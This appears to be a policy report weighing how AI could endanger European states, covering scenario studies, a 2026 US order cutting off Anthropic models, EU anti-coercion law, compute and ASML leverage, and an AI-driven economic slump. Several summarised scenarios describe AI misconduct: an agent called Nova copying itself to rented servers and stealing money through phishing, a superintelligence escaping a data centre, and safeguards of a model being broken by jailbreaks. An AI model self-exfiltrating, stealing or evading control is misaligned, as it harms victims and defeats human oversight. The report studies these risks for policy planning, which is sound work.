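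Cass-Beggs and da Mota think it would probably be too late to stop a hostile superintelligence once it could outthink humanity. They want governments to prevent it from being built. In case that fails, they want governments to be ready, as a last resort, to isolate or destroy the data centre where it runs and, if it has escaped, to shut down the internet and large parts of the world's computing. A government that did this would cause its own country much of the damage of a huge cyberattack, so they also recommend analogue backups. They argue that even a 5% chance of such systems within five years would make it irresponsible to have no plan, so their case for preparing would hold even if the takeover stories were very unlikely.

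### Europe between two great powers

In the Arms Race scenario, the United States secretly pools its three leading AI developers in late 2026. China forms its own consortium and steals American models the following year. Washington then invokes the Foreign Direct Product Rule to stop European companies from selling China chipmaking tools or spare parts, a move that also appears in Europe 2031. The president of the European Commission retaliates by hinting in a speech that the secret American project exists. After Washington threatens to withdraw American AI products from Europe, European leaders soften their statements and announce another investment plan.

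By mid-2028, Chinese leaders fear that superhuman AI could let the United States neutralise their nuclear weapons. They propose a joint pause on military AI and link it to their conduct towards Taiwan. Washington refuses because it could not check whether China was complying. In the Hot War ending, Chinese troops land on Taiwan a month later. Both sides have largely automated their command structures, so retaliatory strikes start within seconds. The story ends after China hits several American data centres and Washington warns that it will treat any further attack on them as a nuclear first strike.

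This could happen without either side having superintelligence, as long as Chinese leaders believe the Americans will have it soon and nobody can prove otherwise. The plot is therefore more plausible than its weapons, some of which are far more advanced than anything in service.

Caution can also fail less dramatically. In the Diplomacy scenario, an American AI agent called Nova copies itself to rented servers in 2027 and makes about $140,000, mostly through phishing and cryptocurrency theft. The sum is small, but the incident shocks the public. Governments pool money for safety research, and the European Commission pledges 35% of the computing capacity in its new "AI gigafactories", which are very large public data centres. In 2029, the United States and China agree to stop releasing more capable models to the public, although both keep developing them in private. In the ending called Unstable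 Pause, this deal cuts off researchers in other countries from the systems they are trying to make safe. By 2031, the United States allows a limited "pilot" of its newest research agents, and China follows within days. Europe has no say in either decision, although it helped pay for the safety work.

CIGI's scenarios also cover who would control a superintelligence that obeys its owners. In one version of Hypercompetition, five companies have one each, two in the United States, two in China and one elsewhere, and governments leave them alone or end up working for them. In another, Washington and Beijing control one each, and a European project is still trying to catch up. In Hyperpower, a single company or government builds superintelligence first and sabotages all rivals. Cass-Beggs and da Mota doubt that even a well-established democracy could restrain a faction that controlled both the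 army and the most powerful AI. They suggest that its citizens might be safer if an international body that included rival military powers ran the system. They also consider it highly unrealistic that people could control a superintelligence built by 2030, but include the possibility because some companies and policymakers are counting on it.

### Dependence without a war

The Big AI scenario has no superintelligence. A few American companies sell AI agents that most businesses come to rely on, and in the ending called Silicon Blackmail they use that reliance against the EU. The two versions of the study differ on how the EU responds. In the web version, the Commission steps up enforcement of its digital laws, two American companies leave, and the other three hint that they may follow. The Commission refuses to yield, and within weeks American companies are pausing their services across the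 EU. In the July 2025 document, the companies threaten to leave over stricter data protection rules. After months of talks, the EU weakens the rules and presents the outcome as a victory. Elections continue and civil liberties remain largely intact, but by 2029 politicians avoid laws that might upset the companies.

Together, the two versions suggest that a dependent EU loses whether it stands firm or gives in. Neither estimates how much revenue the companies would lose by leaving, though the credibility of the threat depends heavily on that figure.

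In Clingendael's dependency scenario, the threat comes from Washington. In late 2025, President Trump makes the EU choose between American and Chinese technology, and the EU complies by dropping most of its ethical rules for AI. American systems then replace white-collar workers on a large scale. Some politicians propose a tax on AI products to stop the outflow of money, but Trump blocks it by threatening to leave NATO. On 4 July 2029, an update that lets humanoid robots look after children pushes up electricity demand until the grid fails in the Netherlands and several other countries. The blackout looks contrived, since grid operators can disconnect some customers to protect the rest. The aftermath is more interesting, as a gadget-loving character named Sytse has to relearn how to plan a route or form an opinion without help, and enjoys it.

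Russia fares worse than the Netherlands in this story. Chinese suppliers install "security updates" that give Beijing control over Russian industry, and power grids and logistics networks stop working in regions that resist. Both blocs therefore use the same kind of leverage on their own partners.

In a second Clingendael scenario, set in 2030, the Netherlands has several successful AI companies, but they are not enough to protect its public finances or its security. AI agents replace junior lawyers, designers and programmers, while most of the profits leave the EU. The government must either raise income tax, which could cripple consumer spending, or cut welfare and healthcare and risk unrest. Worldwide cooperation on AI safety collapses because each bloc wants an advantage. The United Arab Emirates then unveils a cheap energy weapon against missiles. China adapts the design and secretly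 passes it to Russia, which makes Ukraine's drones and missiles useless.

### A European breakdown with almost no AI

In Europe Has Gone to Hell, the harshest of Bertelsmann's four scenarios, illiberal parties win elections in several EU countries in 2026 and 2027, and the United States moves troops and attention to Asia. In early 2028 Russia breaks through Ukraine's lines and installs a friendly government in Kyiv. A newly elected American president signals that he will not oppose further Russian expansion. Russia invades the Baltic states in 2029. Washington sends money and European governments send equipment, but nobody sends significant numbers of troops, and the Baltic states surrender within months. Investment collapses, the European banking system fails by 2032, and by 2035 the EU and the euro have broken up.

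This would meet at least three of this report's four tests for collapse. An alliance fails to defend members under attack, the EU and its currency break up, and several democracies probably turn into autocracies as their governments suppress courts and independent media. In the Clingendael scenarios and the ten endings by Özcan and colleagues, the EU never breaks up while people are still in charge.

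In a second route, Torn Apart and Ground Down, the EU breaks down without Russia invading a member country. American tariffs and a war with Iran set off a global recession in 2026, and illiberal parties win most national elections over the next three years. Germany then moves closer to the United States, while France moves closer to China. Both governments tighten border controls and ignore core parts of EU law, and the EU gradually declines until it stops functioning around 2034.

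Crist and Zabel find the same loop in all their bad futures. A weak economy strengthens illiberal parties, which blame the EU and then block its decisions. This leaves Europe more exposed to outside pressure, which scares off investors and weakens the economy again. Only one of the eight factors in their scenarios is about technology, namely who mainly drives the effects of digitalisation. They mention AI by name only once, as a source of growth in the optimistic scenario.

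### What does AI add?

Some of these stories would hardly change without AI. Washington could pressure Brussels with cloud services alone, as it does in von Thun's counter-story. Tariffs or an oil shock, like layoffs caused by AI, can cause a recession that sets off Crist and Zabel's loop. AI is therefore one of several possible triggers for a break-up of the EU, and an estimate of the danger from AI should not include failures that would have happened anyway.

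AI could still make a familiar crisis worse, partly by speeding it up. The crisis in *Europe Has Gone to Hell* unfolds over nine years, and voters get several chances to change course. In *Hot War*, a month passes between the rejected offer and the landing, and most of the fighting is too fast for people to direct. AI could also disrupt many parts of life at once. If hospitals, banks and ministries all use the same few models, one supplier's withdrawal hits them on the same day. A country that loses a gas supplier can usually buy gas elsewhere at a higher price, but in *Silicon Blackmail* there is no comparable AI to buy. That plot depends on the leading companies staying well ahead, an assumption that critics of *Europe 2031* dispute.

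The scenarios that resemble known political crises could happen without AI, and only the most extreme ones depend on it. Crist and Zabel's work has no counterpart to an attacker with no human leadership, or to a ruler whose machines can replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. These scenarios also have the least evidence and the most speculative assumptions, above all that AI will soon improve itself faster than people can check it.

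### Futures in which institutions adapt

In the happier ending of Diplomacy, Licensed Utopia, the Nova incident leads to a treaty between the United States, China, the EU and dozens of other countries. Companies that build advanced AI need a licence, undergo inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency and pay a 25% tax, which the treaty's members share out according to population and need. This outcome depends on scientific luck as well as diplomacy, because researchers must invent a reliable lie detector for AI and then, only six months later, use it to find a general cure for deceptive behaviour.

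The Arms Race scenario also has a milder ending, called Multipolar World. China blockades Taiwan, and China and the United States threaten each other until Washington backs down from the brink of nuclear war. The EU and several neutral countries then station inspectors at data centres and chip factories. By 2029 the EU has persuaded both powers that it needs its own advanced AI for inspections, since it cannot monitor systems it does not understand. The world is left with three uneasy blocs. Europe gains influence as a trusted inspector, a source of power that Europe 2031 hardly considers, although it is doubtful that Washington and Beijing would both accept an American ally in that role.

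In other scenarios, governments and institutions adapt in smaller ways. In Decentralised Mayhem, an ending of the Plateau scenario, a research collective breaks the safeguards of an open-weight model, and criminals use the unlocked versions for a wave of hacking. NATO starts running its cyber defence centre around the clock, and the EU gives its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, police powers to intervene in emergencies. In CIGI's AI Stall, AI progress almost stops, but widespread use of existing AI raises government revenue, so governments can pay for retraining and income support.

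Bertelsmann's Europe Forged in War describes a scenario in which EU governments build up their armies in time to halt a Russian invasion of Finland and Estonia in 2032, partly by cutting funding for social investment, climate policy and the rule of law. Defence cooperation works even though many of the governments involved are illiberal. The EU could therefore survive as an organisation while democracy declined in many of its member states.

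Europe's Rise is the only Bertelsmann future that Crist and Zabel present as clearly good. In early 2027, less than a year after they published it, heads of government largely end unanimity in key areas through the passerelle clause, a treaty provision for switching to majority voting. But using the clause itself requires unanimity, so every government that benefits from its veto would have to agree to give it up.

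The AI Futures Project has also moved from describing a disaster to proposing a way out in *AI 2040*, which it calls "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. The announcement mentions no other government, although a reader quotes a footnote in which "the governments of the world" negotiate limits on AI and robots. One commenter objects that the plan assumes leaders will, by 2028, believe in a race to superintelligence and connect it with their policy on China. Even then, the commenter argues, an American president who feared AI that much would be more likely to take over the companies than to leave them in private hands and make a deal.

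Almost all the successes follow a scare: a rogue agent, a nuclear standoff, a wave of hacking, or an invasion. The scare has to be large enough to change minds but still leave governments able to act. Even then it doesn't guarantee success, since the Nova incident comes before both the successful treaty and the failed pause.

### Shared weaknesses, opposite warnings

In most of the scenarios set in Europe, governments take too long to decide together, for example when member states quarrel over where to build the gigafactories. They also depend on outsiders for things they cannot quickly replace.

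The agreement between these scenarios is weaker evidence because the writers did not work separately. Juijn co-wrote both Europe 2031 and the ten endings, which may explain why the same American export rule appears in both. The Centre for Future Generations also gathered informal feedback from other AI scenario projects, including AI 2027, and the CIGI report lists both among its examples of scenario studies. Bertelsmann's workshops started from Europe's politics and economy and also identified slow decisions and dependence, which is better evidence that these weaknesses are real.

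The scenarios contradict each other on what to do about AI. Europe 2031 warns against adopting it too slowly, while in Clingendael's scenario, Dutch citizens have adopted so much of it that they struggle to live without it. Cass-Beggs and da Mota fear both using too little AI, which would leave a country behind in wealth and defence, and using too much, which could cause unforeseen failures in critical systems and slowly take away people's say in decisions. They doubt that any country could hold to a sensible middle course alone, because its rivals would be tempted to move faster.

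Part of this conflict disappears if the aim is to be able to switch suppliers. A hospital can use a lot of AI safely if it has a second provider and staff who can still work without either. But being able to switch doesn't prevent people from losing their say, which could happen just as easily with European software.

The scenarios also disagree about whether power over AI is more dangerous when a few hold it or when everyone does. In Decentralised Mayhem, the United States, the EU and China respond to the hackers by banning the publication of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations (floating-point operations). In the web version of Big AI, both endings open with an American restriction on open models at the same threshold. In one ending, Silicon Blackmail, the restriction helps leave Europe with no alternative when the American companies pull out. In the other, The Agent Economy,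 the EU requires publicly funded models to be open, and a European company trains a competitive one in a new European data centre. When one American company withdraws, the other four stay. The same restriction therefore protects Europe from criminals, exposes it to blackmail or spurs it to build its own AI, depending largely on whether Europeans have a good alternative when it takes effect.

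## Can control over access to AI be used to coerce European states?

A government that controls a supplier can coerce another state that depends on what the supplier sells. It can threaten to cut off the supply unless the state meets its demands. The threatened state concedes if it thinks giving in would harm it less than doing without the product or switching to the next best one.

Suppose the United States threatens to cut off a country's access to the best American models. Losing them would cost the country €10 billion, even after its companies had switched to the best replacement, and its government sees a 30% chance that the United States would carry out the threat. The government should then be willing to give up something worth about €3 billion. A better replacement would lower that sum. Distrust would also lower it, because a government that expects the same threat next year gains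 little by giving in this year. The threat is also less believable if carrying it out would hurt the United States.

Cutting off access without making a demand can do just as much damage, but it isn't coercion, because the target has nothing to concede. The only case so far in which Europe lost access to frontier AI involved no demand.

### The American order of June 2026

Until June 2026, American export controls applied mainly to chips and other hardware, according to Martin (2026), in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 for the general public and Mythos 5 mainly for vetted organisations. Three days later, the US government sent a letter ordering the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the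 US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 pm in Washington (11:21 pm in Brussels), so most Europeans learned of the order on 13 June.

The Commerce Department sent the letter, and The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) names Secretary Howard Lutnick as the signatory. Anthropic could not check the nationality of people using the models through shared cloud systems, so it switched both off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, kept working.

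The government cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards. The demonstration it saw consisted largely of asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. Anthropic objected that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak, and that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. It argued that if the government applied this standard to everyone, no developer could release a new frontier model. Anthropic later said the concern had started with a report by researchers at Amazon, its main cloud provider, according to Newsday (2026).

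Washington made no exception for allies. The British government asked for one and was told there was "zero chance", The Next Web reports. To regain access, the EU had to negotiate with the White House, not with Anthropic. The Next Web contradicts itself on how much the EU lost. It reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was still in talks about getting access to Mythos a few days before the order, but also lists ENISA and NATO among the organisations that lost access.

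At the G7 summit in France the following week, President Macron threatened not to buy the American companies' models if someone could "just flip the switch" overnight, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch", and French politicians urged their government to do more for the French AI developer Mistral. In the United States, more than 170 technology executives signed an open letter warning that the order took the best tools away from people who defend computer networks.

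The government lifted the restrictions in stages. In late June it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June, after 18 days, it allowed Fable 5 back onto the market worldwide. Newsday reports that Mythos 5 remained limited to federally approved organisations in the United States. Any European organisation that had been using it was therefore still shut out. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the result as a return to the situation before the order, which was true of Fable 5 but not of Mythos 5.

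Anthropic also promised to let federal authorities test future frontier models before release, to set up teams dedicated to working with the government, and to develop a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for rating jailbreaks. Other developers came under similar control. In early June, President Trump had signed an order that invited companies to let the government vet their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. On 26 June, OpenAI said that, at the administration's request, it would temporarily offer its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only to customers the government had approved.

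### A cut-off without a demand

The June order proves that Washington can take a frontier model away from Europe within hours, without warning or a vote in Congress, but not that it can use this power to obtain something from Europe. No report of the episode mentions an American demand on the EU or a European government, or a concession by one. The order followed an alleged security flaw, and it initially cut off American customers as well.

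Any concessions came from Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted several of the administration's demands, including a request to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report that Bove cites. When the order ended, Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests. This resembles coercion, but the two sides may simply have settled a real disagreement about security.

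The episode is weak evidence of how much a cut-off would hurt Europe. The models had been on sale for three days, so hardly any European company could have reorganised its work around them, and users could return to a slightly older model from the same supplier. In *Europe 2031*, by contrast, companies have spent years building their operations around frontier AI by the time Washington rations it in 2029. A similar order would do more damage as companies grow more dependent on frontier AI.

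Cutting off European states could also become less disruptive for the United States. In June, a ban on foreigners also cut off American users because Anthropic had no way to tell the two groups apart. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, lawyers at Greenberg Traurig advise AI companies and their customers to consider controls based on users' nationality. Once companies have such controls, the government can cut off one country without cutting off everyone else. The approved list for Mythos 5 already allows this kind of selective access for a small number of organisations.

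But every use of this power gives customers a reason to look for another supplier. Macron's threat and the calls to support Mistral came within days. A government that wants to keep Europe dependent would therefore do better to threaten rarely, or only for something it wants very much.

### The Anti-Coercion Instrument

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Anti-Coercion Instrument, addresses this kind of pressure. It defines economic coercion as a foreign state applying or threatening a measure that affects trade or investment in order to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a particular act.

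| Step | Who decides | Normal time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Examine whether the foreign measure is coercion | Commission | 4 months |
| Formally declare that it is | Council, by qualified majority | 8 to 10 weeks |
| Negotiate, and assess whether countermeasures are justified | Commission | 6 months |
| Adopt countermeasures | Commission, with a committee of member states voting on its draft | None |
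| Put them into effect | Commission sets the date | Within 3 months of adoption |

If each step took the full time normally allowed, about 15 months would pass before any countermeasure applied. The Commission can go faster and, in justified cases, skip the final warning to the foreign state. Even so, the June ban ended before an examination would normally have made much progress.

The instrument works better against threats made well in advance than against sudden cut-offs. Once a foreign state threatens to act, the EU can adopt countermeasures that take effect on the day the state carries out its threat. If Washington gave Europe a year to change a law or lose access to AI, the EU could adopt countermeasures during that year, and Washington would know what they were before deciding whether to cut off access.

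The June order would almost certainly have failed the legal test, because it demanded no particular act from Europe. The rationing rule in *Europe 2031* might fail it too. In the story, Washington limits foreign use because computing capacity is scarce and it worries about national security. When French and German ministers ask for better treatment, American officials answer only that their countries' category reflects the state of the relationship. The Commission still concludes that this is coercion, but a sceptical government could reply that nobody has said what Europe must do to end the limits.

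Washington would also have a defence under the regulation. The EU must consider whether the foreign state is acting on a legitimate, internationally recognised concern, and the preamble gives international peace and security as an example. An American government that restricts a model because criminals could use it for hacking has a better claim to this defence than one that does so to get lower taxes on its companies.

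Other episodes in the story fit the law more easily because the threats aim at a specific decision. In 2028, Washington threatens penalties unless the Dutch stop ASML's sales to China. In 2031, it threatens to end access to AI unless it gains control of ASML. But in the story the Commission doesn't open its first examination until 2029, so the EU doesn't use the law in the clearer case of 2028.

### Would the vote have failed?

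In the failed vote that Juijn and colleagues describe, the Netherlands, Ireland, Poland and the Baltic states oppose the countermeasures and Italy abstains. Under the regulation, the Council would first vote on whether coercion exists, and the committee of member states would deal with the countermeasures later.

A qualified majority requires 15 of the 27 member states and 65% of the EU's population, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. With rounded population estimates for 2025 and an EU total of about 450 million, the states named in the story add up as follows.

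| State | Population (millions) | Share of the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 59 | 13.1% |
| Poland | 36.5 | 8.1% |
| Netherlands | 18 | 4.0% |
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | 6 | 1.4% |
| Ireland | 5.5 | 1.2% |
| Total | 125 | about 28% |

That would leave 20 states with about 72% of the population in favour, so the proposal would pass. To block it, the opponents need more than 35% of the population, which means adding roughly 33 million people. Spain, France or Germany alone would be enough. Otherwise, they would need several middle-sized countries, such as Romania, Czechia and Hungary together. They could also block the proposal if six more states of any size refused to support it.

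The story's list of opponents may be incomplete, so the vote isn't impossible. But it needs at least one large country or a group of others to side with Washington, and the story doesn't explain who would do so or why. Germany might be a candidate, since American car tariffs force it to back down a year later. In 2029, however, it has just lost part of its AI supply and has sent ministers to Washington to complain.

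By the same calculation, it would be hard to divide the EU by treating some members better than others. In the story the Netherlands keeps unrestricted access, but it has only 4% of the EU's population. To be sure of stopping a vote, Washington would have to sway countries with more than a third of the EU's people, either by exempting them from the restrictions or by frightening them. Poland and the Baltic states would be easier to frighten than Spain because they already depend on American troops.

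### ASML and the European market

The EU could also retaliate if Washington restricted access, most obviously through ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines. In *Europe 2031*, cutting off machines and maintenance to chip factories in Arizona is the countermeasure that would hurt the United States most, but Europe might not be able to withstand the American response.

Europe 2031's figures suggest that ASML will give Europe more leverage over time. The report estimates that the world's AI compute used to grow 3.4-fold a year, grows about 2.2-fold now, and will grow only 1.25-fold by 2031. It attributes the slowdown mainly to a shortage of capacity in extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, for which only ASML makes the machines. It expects there to be around 700 of these machines in 2031. If half of their output went into AI chips, they could produce 390 to 430 gigawatts of compute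 between 2026 and 2031, only a little more than the 370 gigawatts in the forecast. A country that wants more compute in those years will struggle to get it without new machines.

Still, withholding ASML's machines would take effect more slowly than switching off an AI model. A factory that doesn't receive a new machine keeps producing with its old ones, so chip supplies suffer only much later. Refusing maintenance would work faster. But most of the factories for the most advanced chips are in Taiwan, so a ban limited to Arizona would not affect the main source of American AI chips. A ban that also covered Taiwan would hurt the whole world, including Europe.

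EU law also limits retaliation. Countermeasures under the Anti-Coercion Instrument must not exceed the harm done to the EU, and the Commission must try to spare European companies. If Washington halved Europe's AI supply, a matching restriction on chipmaking machines might be lawful, but stopping America's chip production altogether probably would not be.

American retaliation would fall on people other than those who would gain most from resisting. In the 2028 episode of the Dutch edition by Juijn and colleagues, Washington threatens sanctions that could include criminal liability for individual managers, and ASML can't risk finding out whether Washington is bluffing. Holding out would be easier if other member states promised to share ASML's losses.

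Institut Montaigne's *Autonomy or Indispensability* argues that Europe's position in chipmaking can serve as a deterrent, since others would avoid harming a region whose technology they need, and that this is more realistic than making every kind of chip in Europe. The Centre for Future Generations' *Securing chip access through strategic indispensability* recommends that the Commission map both Europe's dependence on others and their dependence on Europe, and prepare a coordinated response to any threat to its chip supply. Such deterrence works only if Washington believes that the Dutch government would act and that the rest of the EU would support it.

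Washington could also put pressure on ASML, the company that Europe would use against it. Sterling writes in *Chinese and US risks mean EU chip sector faces a 'bleak future'* that a July 2026 report by Institut Montaigne and the EU's Institute for Security Studies counted a possible American block on ASML's exports to China among the dangers to Europe's chip industry.

Europe's second source of leverage is its market, which would give it much less leverage if compute became very scarce. Juijn told Science|Business that even the EU's AI Act depends on American companies wanting to keep their European customers.

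The June ban gives mixed evidence on this point. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had annual revenue of nearly $47 billion, according to DW, so it had good reason to want its foreign customers back. It criticised the government openly, whereas the AI companies in *Europe 2031* complain only in private. But its interest in foreign customers did not prevent the order. Neither the British request nor Macron's threat visibly changed the terms, and OpenAI accepted limits on its own model two weeks later. European customers may give American companies a reason to argue with Washington, but Washington decides whether to restrict access.

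### Building data centres with American companies

The third means of protection is to have more AI compute in Europe, which has little. Clemens Fuest, president of the German research institute ifo, puts Europe's share of the world total below 5%, compared with 75% for the United States and 15% for China. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI data centres in Europe* cites similar figures by Epoch AI, about 5% for the EU and almost 75% for the United States. Europe 2031 puts China's share at about 11% by power use but only about 5% by computing capacity, because Chinese chips need more electricity for the same work.

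Europe 2031 projects that, without new policies, European capacity will grow from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to 21 gigawatts in 2031. Europe's share would rise to 8% in 2028 and then drop back to slightly above 5% as others build faster. "Europe" here includes Norway and the United Kingdom, so the EU alone would control less. France would have 37% of the European total.

The recommendation is for Europe to reach 15% of the world total by 2031, or about 55 of 370 gigawatts. Data centres drawing that much power all year would use about 480 terawatt-hours (TWh), the figure Kaltheuner compares with Germany's consumption. Actual use would probably be lower, because data centres rarely run at full power all the time. Europe is also due to have 21 gigawatts anyway, so the recommendation would add around 34 gigawatts. At full power, that would use close to 300 TWh a year, which is still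 an enormous amount to find in five years.

Juijn argues that Europe should do this with American companies because it has no faster way. The Commission wants to triple data centre capacity in the EU and expects this to require €200 billion by 2036. Juijn told Science|Business that the large American cloud companies spend that much on AI data centres in a single quarter of 2026. He would prefer European owners and sustainable power but considers this no longer feasible. He thinks Europe should also build up its own cloud industry but needs a solution in the meantime.

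Others support building more but don't necessarily accept his choice of partners. After the June ban, Fuest called for more data centres, chip factories and energy supply in the EU. Testimony published by RAND recommends that the EU set its compute target as a share of the world total, as Europe 2031 does. Europe could meet a target of tripling its capacity while its share kept falling.

Kaltheuner objects first to what Europe would have to offer to attract American companies. Chip supply is close to its limit, so Europe would have to outbid Virginia and the Gulf states, which often have cheaper power and simpler planning rules. She expects the companies to ask for tax breaks, looser environmental rules and guaranteed electricity, as they already do in American states. Europe would also compete for chips with Canada, Japan and South Korea, the countries that Europe 2031 wants as partners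 in a bargaining coalition.

Her second objection is that the data centres would depend on demand for American models. Ordinary cloud services run on different, much cheaper hardware than frontier AI, so the planned capacity makes sense only if Europeans use large models on a huge scale. The leading ones come from American companies and run mostly on American clouds. Kaltheuner compares the plan to building "a quickly depreciating factory for someone else's cars". European robotics would need far less compute. Even if Washington never cut off access, American companies would still set the models' prices and terms of use.

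The June ban supports her on one point, because a data centre in France would not have kept Fable 5 running. The ban applied to foreigners everywhere, and Anthropic, which controlled the model and had to follow American law, obeyed by switching the models off. The Commission has similarly criticised the "sovereign cloud" services that American companies offer in Europe for leaving customers exposed to foreign laws and interruptions. Its draft law would still let American providers keep expanding, with stricter requirements for more sensitive public services.

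Timing is also a problem for Juijn's proposal. Even if Europe had decided in 2026 to build at this scale, Europe 2031 expects most of the extra capacity to start work only in 2030 or 2031, and in the story the rationing begins in April 2029. The recommended data centres would therefore open too late to prevent this turning point as intended, though a large construction programme might give American companies a reason to lobby against rationing before the centres open.

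Whether data centres in Europe would protect Europeans from an American cut-off depends largely on who owns the chips. If American companies own them, European governments can threaten to seize them or cut off their power, which gives the United States more to lose from a cut-off. But carrying out the threat would also stop whatever services Europeans still had. If European companies own the chips, they can load another model after a cut-off. Kaltheuner notes that the hardware in such centres can in principle run any large model, and suggests that Europe adapt open-weight models or train smaller ones of its own.

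European cloud companies can't justify buying that hardware today without customers for large open-weight models, and those customers go to American clouds because the European companies lack the hardware. Kaltheuner wants governments to become the first large customers. Their contracts could pay for a replacement that is already running when the next order arrives, though it would probably be weaker than the American model it replaced.

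## Could an AI-driven economic shock bring down governments or the euro?

AI could also bring down a European government without any foreign threat, by ruining its finances. *Europe 2031* describes such a scenario in its chapter on 2030. People lose their jobs to AI, or their employers lose customers to foreign rivals that use AI better. The government collects less tax and pays more in benefits, so it borrows more, and investors demand higher interest. Some investors move their money abroad, and voters turn against whoever is in office. There is much better evidence for the later steps, which Europe has seen before, than for the first.

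### A memo from June 2028

The best-known account of how AI could cause a slump is American. Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, published on 22 February 2026, is written as an investment memo from June 2028. Citrini is a small research firm, and its founder, James van Geelen, developed the idea with the AI entrepreneur Alap Shah. They call it a scenario, not a prediction. In the memo, American unemployment has reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500 index of large companies has fallen 38% from its October 2026 peak.

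The trouble starts because AI works well. Companies can use it to build much of their own business software, so software suppliers have to cut prices. The suppliers lay off staff and spend part of the savings on AI, and other companies do the same. In the memo's example, a company cuts its annual spending on employees from $100 million to $70 million and raises its AI spending from $5 million to $20 million. Its total costs fall even though its AI budget quadruples, which is why weak demand doesn't stop the spending on AI.

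In Citrini's scenario, a product manager who earned $180,000 ends up driving for Uber on $45,000, and people like her push down the wages of existing drivers. White-collar workers hold half of American jobs but account for about three-quarters of discretionary spending, so a recession follows by the second quarter of 2027. Until then, official figures look healthy because they include everything AI produces, even though little of the income reaches ordinary shoppers. Citrini calls this "Ghost GDP".

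The damage then spreads to lenders. Investment funds have lent heavily to software companies on the assumption that customers would keep renewing their subscriptions. Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, breaks the terms of a $5 billion loan. Life insurers hold much of this kind of debt, so the losses reach household savings, and markets crash in November 2027. By mid-2028, house prices are falling in San Francisco and Seattle, and investors have begun to doubt mortgages that were sound when banks granted them.

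The memo's section on India, whose IT companies export services worth over $200 billion a year, is the most relevant to Europe. In the memo, AI undercuts Indian programmers, foreign clients cancel their contracts, and the rupee falls 18% in four months. By early 2028 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) is in preliminary talks with the government. A European country could lose an export industry in the same way, even if its own companies never replaced anyone with AI. If it used the euro, it would have no currency of its own that could fall and make its other exports cheaper.

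### The sell-off and the rebuttals

American shares fell when trading resumed after the weekend, but the memo was at most one of several causes. Linas, in *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a financial technology newsletter, attributes an 821-point drop in the Dow Jones index to the memo and lists falls of 6.6% for DoorDash, 9% for the investment firm KKR and almost 13% for IBM. However, new American tariffs took effect in the same days, as Brady (2026) notes in a newsletter for *Fortune*, and IBM fell after Anthropic announced that its models could handle COBOL, an old programming language. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) says more cautiously that the dip may have been the first "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

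*The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, an article on the economics blog Noahpinion, questions whether analysts who follow Visa and Mastercard had really never considered AI until a blogger mentioned those companies. It suggests that share prices probably fell because of panic selling. If so, the fall shows how nervous investors were, but is little evidence of whether Citrini was right.

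The most detailed rebuttal came from Citadel Securities (2026), a large trading firm. It argues that if AI lets companies produce more at lower cost, either prices fall and customers have money left over, or profits rise and the owners spend them, invest them or pay tax on them. National accounts record every sale as both output and spending, so measured output cannot boom while total demand collapses. Citadel also expects the price of compute to rise as companies automate more, until people are cheaper for some tasks. A lasting slump would require AI to replace nearly all workers, with little new investment and no response from governments.

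This argument refutes Ghost GDP if the phrase is taken literally. But output in Citrini's memo falls from early 2027, and the accounting doesn't rule that out. Profits may also take time to turn into spending, and in the meantime people who took out loans based on their old salaries can default. Nobody knows how large this effect would be because, as Noahpinion complains, Citrini never sets out an economic model.

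In a milder scenario, output could grow while wages don't. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, describes the "Engels' pause" of the late 18th and early 19th centuries, when British output per person rose while wages stagnated. The economic historian Robert Allen, who coined the term, thinks Britain and the United States have been in another such pause since the early 1970s. An AI-driven pause would still erode the revenue of any state that mostly taxes wages, though slowly rather than in a crash.

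Citadel's reassurance also depends on governments stepping in. France and Italy might be unable to borrow enough to do so during the slump because, unlike the United States, they don't borrow in a currency that their own central bank issues.

### What the job figures show

Citadel's figures from February 2026 showed no sign of a collapse. American unemployment was 4.28%, job advertisements for software engineers were up 11% on the year, and the share of adults using generative AI at work every day was roughly stable. But an advertisement may not lead to a hire, and software engineers may be in demand precisely because companies are building AI. Averages can hide losses among particular groups, such as graduates looking for a first job. The figures also predate Claude Mythos and the other models released since.

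They don't cover Europe either. French unemployment was 8.2% in September 2026, but France had other problems that year. Reporter.gr's *Γαλλικά ομόλογα*, a Greek report on the French bond market, mentions sharply slowing growth, an energy shock from war in the Middle East, and two interest rate rises by the European Central Bank (ECB). A French recession in the winter of 2026 would therefore not be evidence of an AI shock.

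### From lost wages to a budget gap

A rough calculation shows how much AI layoffs could cost a government. Suppose AI replaces 5% of a country's workers and none of them finds a new job in the first year. Suppose also that wages make up half of GDP, the state takes 40% of wages in taxes and social contributions, and unemployment benefits cover 60% of lost pay.

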